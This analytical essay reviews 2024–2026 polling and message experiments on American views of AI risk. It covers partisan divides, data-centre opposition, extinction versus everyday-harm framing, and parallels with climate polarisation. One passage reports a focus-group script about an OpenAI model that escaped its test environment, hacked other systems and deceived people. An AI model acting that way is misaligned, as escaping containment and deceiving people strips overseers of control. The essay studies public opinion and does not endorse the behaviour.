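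Nobody knows how the public would respond to an honest message about how far experts agree. If the gateway belief model is right, the effect would depend on what people already believed about expert opinion. "Half" might surprise a reader who thought only cranks worry about extinction, but reassure one who thought most experts do, much as Kerr and Wilson's 63% message lowered students' estimates of agreement. Readers might also take a 5% chance of disaster to mean that everything will probably be fine.

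The experiments on consensus messages and "socially good" AI tested support for a benefit rather than a warning. Researchers don't seem to have tested how people respond to learning how many experts fear extinction, or how widely those experts disagree. One experiment could test both by giving a random third of participants the sentence above, another third the same sentence with the range of expert estimates, and the rest an unrelated text. Half of each group would then read a rebuttal from a skeptic such as LeCun, because the public would soon hear one. The version that admits disagreement might persuade fewer people at first but lose less of its effect after the rebuttal.

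## Whether views of AI risk are dividing by party

In 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to worry about AI. In June, a Pew Research Center survey found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing presence in everyday life, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an October survey of 2,519 adults, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society.

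But in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned. The parties may have settled into agreement by 2025, or Democrats may have been overtaking Republicans in concern and the two happened to be level that year. Later polls offer some evidence about which explanation is right.

### Trust has moved more than expectations of harm

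The best evidence of partisan sorting comes from surveys that repeat a question. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares a survey from February 17–23, 2026 with one from 2024. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. In the table, a positive gap means more Democrats than Republicans gave the answer.

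| Answer | Earlier survey | Later survey | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% | Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% | −16 → 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew) | Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% | Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% | −1 → 12 |
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative (Annenberg) | Democrats 45%, Republicans 38% | Democrats 41%, Republicans 36% | 7 → 5 |
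| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | Democrats 77%, Republicans 53% | Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% | 24 → 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area (Annenberg) | Democrats 57%, Republicans 39% | Democrats 69%, Republicans 54% | 18 → 15 |

The partisan gap in confidence in the government swung by 29 points in two years, during which the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. Party can also affect trust in ways that don't depend on who is president. Tech Brew reports that 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trust the European Union to regulate AI.

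Concern about AI may also depend partly on which party holds the presidency, since Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. If so, the gap should reverse again under the next Democratic president. The climate gap has not reversed in this way, and Democrats have remained the more convinced party whoever was president.

The partisan gap in views of several AI companies has also widened. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These are points on a reputation score, so they are not comparable with Pew's percentages, but in both polls Republicans had warmed to the industry relative to Democrats.

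Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The small gap could mean that few people have a partisan opinion of Anthropic. It could also mean that Republicans came to view AI companies in general more favorably, but viewed Anthropic less favorably because it had defied their president, and the two effects offset each other. Anthropic's gap for 2024 would help to distinguish these explanations, but Axios doesn't give it.

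The gaps between the parties in the Annenberg surveys hardly changed in four months. With about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans in each survey, chance could produce changes of 2 or 3 points. Republicans are usually warier of regulation than Democrats, so the 22-point gap over regulating AI may have existed since people first thought about the question.

Expectations of harm from AI also differ more by use and age than by party. In the June and July survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the country to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users, a gap five times as wide as the one between the parties. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Among adults under 30, 47% expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Views on regulation, by contrast, differ more by party than by use or age.

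### A wider gap in September 2026

AI risk became a leading news story in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes how a researcher quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. President Trump attacked the "doomers" online that week, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026).

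Four polls followed within two weeks. A poll for Politico surveyed 2,064 adults on September 13–15 (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). An online poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16 (*Trump and AI*, 2026). YouGov polled Americans on September 18–21 (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026), and AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

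| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| Pause AI development to reduce risks (Politico) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
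| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The parties differ least on whether the danger exists. Politico reported that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, combining the 26% who called the risk moderate, the 20% who called it significant and the 17% who said destruction was almost certain. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to say it was almost certain. Few people can have checked the arguments for near-certain extinction, so many who gave this answer may have been expressing unease more than predicting extinction.

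The last row of the table is the best sign that opinion is starting to divide by party. Between May 29 and June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. Four months later, AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 points, mostly because the Republican figure was much lower.

The two pollsters worded their questions differently. Some people in YouGov's poll gave none of the three answers about pace, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's chose one, but that difference can't explain the fall. Pressing undecided Republicans to choose should have raised the share who said "too fast" or left it unchanged. However, the pollsters recruit people differently and may differ in how they count independents who lean toward a party. The result would be much more convincing if AP-NORC asked its own question again.

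A change like this would not have shown up in the national average. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%.

It is also unclear how long the gap will last, because all four polls came soon after a burst of warnings and a presidential attack on the people giving them. By early October, opinion of AI had recovered slightly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans were more favorable than average.

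### Staying ahead of China

Slowing AI development conflicts with goals that many Republicans care about. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes Politico's finding that many Americans, and Trump voters in particular, want the US to keep its lead over other countries, including China. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with other countries and growing the economy highly important, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. These differences resemble the climate dispute in Western Europe, where parties have tended to divide more over the cost of action than over the danger.

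Competition with China may not explain much of the gap in support for a pause, though. Support for a pause was 16 points lower than belief in at least a moderate risk among Trump voters and 12 points lower among Harris voters, and that four-point difference is small for a poll of this size. Politico's question set reducing risks against the benefits of more advanced AI. It did not mention China, and might have divided people more if it had.

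The public isn't necessarily closely divided, even when asked to choose directly between caution and competition. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prefer speed, but majorities in every group chose caution. Politico's respondents were more evenly split when asked whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. That wording states a downside of caution, which the word "careful" doesn't suggest.

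### How far Republicans follow the president

Trump has given Republicans a clear elite cue. He opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and he dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Republican voters have only partly followed him. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved and 10% weren't sure.

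The undecided Republicans are the most likely to change their views if the dispute continues. Many probably don't know what Trump's policy is, since only 42% of Republicans said he puts innovation first. If they learn his position, some may adopt it and others may disagree with him.

Other politicians are sending mixed signals. Rothschild describes Democrats as "all over the map" on AI and other Republicans as more nuanced than Trump. Tech Brew reports a growing split between populist Republicans and the party's Silicon Valley allies. In summer 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have restricted states' power to regulate AI. The parties in Congress split on the environment before the public did, so a near-unanimous vote is a good sign for anyone hoping to keep AI out of party politics. But it was only one vote, and senators may have wanted to protect their states' powers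 whatever they thought of AI.

Voters haven't divided by party over which level of government should regulate AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 15% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted the states to lead on regulation, while 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead. A third of all respondents weren't sure.

Neither party has a secure lead on the issue. In these polls, how much support each party appears to have depends on whether voters can decline to choose.

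- In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats. According to The Washington Times (2026), 33% said neither party was adequate and 24% saw little difference.
- In a New York Times/Siena poll released in September, which Rothschild describes, Republicans led by 42% to 40%. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led.
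- By the end of September, independents were siding with Democrats on AI, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The same poll found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

In AP-NORC's poll, only about half of each party's supporters said their own party was better equipped to handle AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

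Opinion can still look deeply partisan when a question names politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump of regulating AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) notes that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues tested, and suggests that people don't yet associate AI with party lines. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because the gap on prescription drug prices was 66 points. Stronger evidence is that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans thought Harris would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration.

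### Data centers as a local dispute

Opposition to data centers, which house the computers that run AI, has grown in both parties. Between two Annenberg surveys four months apart, it rose by 12 percentage points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, and by the summer most Republicans opposed new data centers in their area. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, so it can show that individuals changed their minds. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls from the November midterms in which large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their community.

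Republicans and Democrats who oppose data centers may do so for different reasons. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about the environmental effects of AI. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for environmental protection. Some of the Republicans who oppose a data center presumably have other objections, such as noise, the loss of farmland or distrust of the company building it.

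People who oppose a data center also don't necessarily fear AI. While opposition rose by 12 points, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. A resident can fight a data center over its water use and still think that talk of extinction is absurd, so campaigners for a pause in AI development may not get these residents' support. The dispute could still slow partisan sorting, because it lets Republican politicians criticize the industry with their own voters' support.

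### Company heads who ask to be slowed down

The best-known people calling for a slowdown are heads of AI companies, not Democratic politicians, and one of them, Elon Musk, backed Trump in 2024. Their involvement makes it harder to present warnings about AI as one party's cause.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, though, about half thought that leaders who warn AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. A warning about one's own product can persuade people who distrust the speaker, as long as they don't see it as an advertisement.

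These results aren't broken down by party, so they can't show whether Republicans have begun to discount the warnings. If they have, distrust of AI companies is unlikely to be the reason, because Republicans now have more confidence in those companies than Democrats do. A Republican who trusts the industry might take its leaders' warnings more seriously, but might also conclude that the companies are responsible enough not to need regulation.

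### How climate opinion looked before it divided

Parties that broadly agree on an issue can still divide over it quickly. Before Clinton's campaign for the Kyoto treaty in 1997, 68% of strong Republicans thought the world had been warming, yet strong Republicans and strong Democrats moved apart within about three months. That 68% is higher than the 60% of Trump voters who now see a moderate or greater risk to humanity from AI, or the 58% of Republicans who say government has done too little to regulate it.

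The autumn of 2026 resembles the autumn of 1997 in several ways. In both, a president took a side, the news covered the issue intensely, and the proposed remedy had a cost. Average opinion nationwide also stayed level while the gap between the parties apparently widened.

The main difference between climate change and AI is which side the president took. Clinton warned about climate change, so Republicans who doubted the danger could agree with their own leaders and oppose the other party at the same time. Trump plays down the danger of AI, and Democratic leaders haven't united in warning about it. A Republican who worries about AI has to disagree with the president but doesn't have to side with the Democrats. That position would become more uncomfortable if the next Democratic presidential candidate made pausing AI development a central promise.

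People also have more direct experience of AI than they had of global warming in 1997. In Annenberg's summer survey, 79% of adults had used AI at least once in the past month. That experience gives them something besides party to base an opinion on, though they may learn more from it about how well AI writes emails than about whether anyone could lose control of it.

### Outside the United States

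Worry about AI is common in other countries. Tech Brew reports that in a Pew survey of people around the world, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 42% were equally concerned and excited. These averages combine people of all political views, so they don't show whether the left and right disagree about AI in any country. Other countries may not follow the American pattern on AI, since political views only weakly predict climate skepticism in most of them.

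## Extinction or everyday harm: tests of messages about AI

People who want stricter controls on AI disagree about which dangers to emphasize in public. Some think warnings of extinction are too remote or frightening to make anyone act, and that campaigns should talk about near-term harms such as job losses. Others warn about extinction because they think it could happen. According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has publicly backed such a warning. Talking only about jobs would leave out a danger he takes seriously.

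The choice of message may also affect which policies the public demands. Anger about chatbots that harm teenagers could lead to age limits, which would not stop a company from building a system it can't control. Warnings of extinction may work better on politicians than on the public. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* favors campaigning on everyday harms, but it reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction warnings to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

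Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction doesn't seem to make it a political priority for voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. So about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 in 27) named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but the difference is small.

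### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, propose three psychological barriers to warnings of extinction:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** Reminders of death make people anxious and defensive, so they dismiss the message.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** If an AI system's abilities double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Someone who expects the first four months' gain to repeat at a steady pace would predict only a tenfold increase in three years, and would find talk of runaway progress absurd.
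- **Lack of personal experience.** People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these barriers from work in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Their results fit the first barrier poorly. Messages about children did well in their test, although focus-group participants associated that theme with teenagers' suicides. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than messages about extinction.

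The 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* is another difficulty, because the researchers accept that it changed public opinion. They reply that many people at the time still remembered the Second World War. If that explanation is right, the obstacle is lack of experience rather than fear of death.

They also point out that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through September 2025. That evidence is now out of date, because warnings about AI led the news a year later.

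### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact their local representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well and had the most consistent scores. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well as a theme, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk had the lowest average and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

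This method, known as MaxDiff, stops people from rating every message highly, but it can't show whether any message works. Suppose 4% of people would sign a petition without seeing a message, 12% after a message about jobs, 11% after one about children and 10% after one about extinction. If people accurately sensed these small differences, they would consistently rank extinction last, even though it more than doubled the share of people who signed.

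The test had no control group and did not record whether anyone acted. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job security to politics, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. That is a reason to doubt that the most popular theme would also produce the most activism.

The researchers kept the messages similar in length, but the messages differed in approach as well as theme. Some warned of a risk, while others appealed to consensus, described what other people were doing or told a story. One story read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so badly that it pulled the mental-health theme's average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. Three messages are too few to establish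 that a theme fails when one of them can change the average that much.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their co-authors work for the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The foundation had already argued in a press release, *On the razor's edge*, that AI's effects on jobs, families and relationships were creating the conditions for civic action. The paper presents the message test as validation of a similar argument.

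These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, but they don't clearly suggest a bias against extinction messages. The researchers consider the existential risk real and say early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had little reason to want that theme to come last.

### Audiences that might respond

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audience segments, drawn from a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions, then picked out the groups that were both concerned about AI and politically active.

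| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Typical members | Highly educated, keen users of AI | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
| Main concern about AI | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations and society |
| Political activity | Protest much more than average | Vote and sign petitions |

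The researchers describe both groups as particularly receptive to messages about everyday harms, but the message test does not show this. It used a separate American sample four months later, and the researchers do not report results for either group. People who already sign petitions may be easy to recruit with almost any message. The World Guardians also worry about AI making decisions in war, so some of them might respond to warnings of catastrophe.

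Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* divides Britons into six "AI mindsets" and says these reveal more than demographics do. This is unsurprising, because the report sorted people partly by how concerned and excited they were about AI. As with the climate segments, the mindsets are useful for messaging only if different groups need different messages.

### A British trial with a real petition

A randomized, preregistered trial by the research group Social Change Lab also found that messages about extinction motivated people least. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI in the March 2026 trial. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

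A top score of exactly 100 suggests the index is relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. The petition figure is for the whole sample, so it can't show how many more signatures one harm produced than another. Even so, extinction has now come last in two countries with two different methods, which makes a fluke less likely. The results for jobs are less consistent. Jobs came first in the American test, which did not include environmental harm, but scored much lower than environmental harm in Britain.

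Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. The researchers did not assign people's anger at random, so those who were already politically active may have been angrier.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* appears to contradict both tests. In that poll, people rated extinction and the replacement of humans as top reasons not to develop advanced AI. But a reason that leads people to oppose a technology may not persuade them to spend an evening campaigning against it. The institute also has an interest in the result because it campaigns on the issue.

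Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". The computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to this kind of research in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organizations that survey the public to find out what will turn people against AI. His objection is strong when a campaign chooses a harm only because it alarms people, but much weaker when the campaign is testing how to explain a danger it believes in.

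### Making the danger seem closer

Making a threat from AI seem less remote may not make people more worried about it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told different groups of Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates.

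*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports more success with personalized simulations, which people wrote with an AI system. In two studies, the simulations made long-term risks feel closer, but they changed attitudes less consistently.

A real incident may be more convincing than a date or an imagined future. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate messages as they heard them. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

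The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says that catastrophic risk no longer seemed to them like implausible fearmongering.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not assign the scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the message, for example replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The incident is therefore a promising but unproven explanation for the improvement. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those policies might not need to convince people that catastrophe is a danger.

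### Scientists, journalists and company heads

A randomized experiment found that the messenger made almost no difference, although the conservatives' reaction to Musk, Altman and Amodei suggests that it matters who is speaking. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a text about either AI's environmental benefits or its energy use and emissions, or no text. They attributed each text to a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

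| Change compared with the control group | Scientist | News outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Text about benefits | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Text about harms | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The source significantly affected only one outcome, people's preference for refrigerators with AI. Both versions relied on scientific expertise, because the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings. The result is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to speakers with an obvious motive, such as a company head warning about their own product, or to speakers from different parties.

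As with many climate messages, opinion about the facts changed more than opinion about policy. The text about harms lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5, on a scale of the same length. It also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. This is some evidence that concern about an everyday harm will spread to larger ones. However, participants answered minutes after reading, and pessimism about humanity's future with AI isn't the same as fear of extinction.

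### An hour at Harvard

People who hear a full argument about extinction may respond differently from people who read one sentence about it. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. A moderator, Greg Kestin, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

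The two men report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

The median overstates how much participants' answers changed. Participants chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which the researchers record as 50% and 70%. The average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, and newcomers changed theirs the most.

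| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' decline comes from just two people. The newcomers weren't typical of the public, since they had chosen to attend an event about a book on human extinction. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether attendees were persuaded or just wanted to give the answer the speaker had argued for. Offering half of the applicants a seat at a later event and surveying them in the meantime would have provided a comparison.

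The survey didn't measure whether people would commit to act, so it can't test the claim that messages about extinction fail to mobilize them. An evaluation of British climate events did measure a political action. CAST's *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026) reports that each earlier screening of a film in a constituency was associated with 17% higher weekly odds that its member of parliament would sign the campaign's call. Places with many screenings probably had more activists to begin with, but researchers testing messages about AI could use the same kind of outcome.

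### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection to extinction warnings is that they distract from harms already happening. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its near-term harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content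 but not in style.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Outcome | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause near-term harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of near-term harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
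| Impact of near-term harm if it occurs (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible but did not consistently reduce concern about near-term harm. Participants thought near-term harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

The estimate of −0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, though it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The result did not recur in the larger June experiment, whose published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. A large distraction effect on that measure is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

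The experiments tested whether messages about extinction distract individuals from everyday harms, which is a narrower claim than many critics make. Survey respondents can worry more about everything, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings can't add two on extinction without dropping two others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the results as evidence against distraction among individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulation.

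The claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes one version, in which the talk distracts by increasing hype and investment. The paper argues that ChatGPT more plausibly caused the investment, which then caused the fear. Researchers could compare budgets and hearings before and after major extinction warnings, though other events would make it hard to tell what the warnings caused.

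### Which findings about fear have been carried over from climate

Much of the advice about frightening AI messages relies on climate and health research. The AI experiments test only part of it.

| Finding from climate or health research | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|
| Alarming messages can change how people see a risk | Tested: existential headlines made existential harm seem more possible |
| Alarming messages don't reliably lead to action | Partly tested: extinction ranked last twice, but the themes differed in more than how frightening they were |
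| A message of doom can lower policy support among skeptics | Assumed |
| Fear works better when people know what they can do | Mostly assumed |
| Lasting distress can accompany either action or withdrawal | Assumed |

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) offers seven projects to people who fear an AI catastrophe but feel they can't make a difference. This follows the advice from fear-appeal research, but Wiblin doesn't test whether such projects turn fear into action.

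The evidence on hopelessness is weaker still. The Harvard survey covered probability, confidence and priorities but not despair, and Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern judgments of risk. Neither study can show whether extinction warnings leave people anxious for months or make them give up.

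## Arguments for applying climate lessons to AI

AI campaigners also look to climate change for lessons about party politics. They want to keep AI risk from dividing Americans as climate change did, and their argument has four premises:

1. The way people communicated about climate change helped divide the public.
2. The same process can divide the public over AI.
3. Communicators can prevent this.
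4. Preventing it would lead to better policy.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The advice could still be worth following if it takes a campaign little money or effort.

### Did communicators divide the public over climate change?

Politicians, industry and the cost of the Kyoto treaty seem to have done more to divide Americans over climate change than the wording of any message. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI campaigners should learn from climate change, but it also makes a good case for this objection. Climate campaigners appealed to universal concerns, such as polar bears and children's futures, and the parties divided anyway. The essay attributes the division to industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes and to remedies that resembled what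 the left already wanted.

However, campaigners choose their allies and proposals as well as their words. According to the essay, climate activists also took up so many other causes that skeptical Republicans came to see climate policy as part of an agenda they disliked. Environmental groups could also have courted Republican politicians in the 1990s as eagerly as Democratic ones. This might have helped, although a Democratic president would still have championed the treaty. The first premise therefore supports advice about allies and policies better than advice about slogans.

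### Would AI divide people in the same way?

Some evidence suggests that politicizing AI would not increase polarization. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action and less supportive of extreme petitions. The paper concludes that politicizing AI reduced polarization.

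But people's views on automation are a poor guide to their views on extinction, and reading one narrative is unlike hearing party leaders disagree for years. In *Seductive Salience*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects that once AI gets wide attention, people will tie it to existing fights, such as those over Trump and the big technology companies. AI now has that attention. In an exit poll from the November midterms, cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

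Six differences between climate change and AI also bear on the second premise.

AI is likely to change much faster than the climate, as Steve Newman points out in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. The partisan gap over whether global warming has begun took almost three decades to pass 50 points. If governments make their main decisions about AI within a few years, a gap that wide is less likely to have formed by then. A smaller gap could still open within months, as one did over the climate in 1997.

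Newman also notes that scientists can measure warming objectively, but not the risks of AI. This difference makes division more likely, because people who can't check a forecast of those risks have to decide whom to trust, and many will trust their own party. But the difference may not matter much, since the temperature record didn't keep Americans from dividing over the climate.

For decades, few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem, but many AI developers warn about their own products. This makes partisan division less likely, because Republicans can hear the warning from business leaders. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning by Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that development must slow down. Other Trump allies call such warnings a ploy by the leading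 companies to lock in favorable regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says companies that want to slow down can do so themselves.

Personal use of AI probably also makes partisan division less likely, because it gives people something besides party to judge AI by. *The Politics of AI* reports that in early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for education, so it seems to reflect the jobs Democrats and Republicans hold more than their views of AI. But if AI eliminates the jobs of one party's voters first, personal experience with AI could start to divide the parties.

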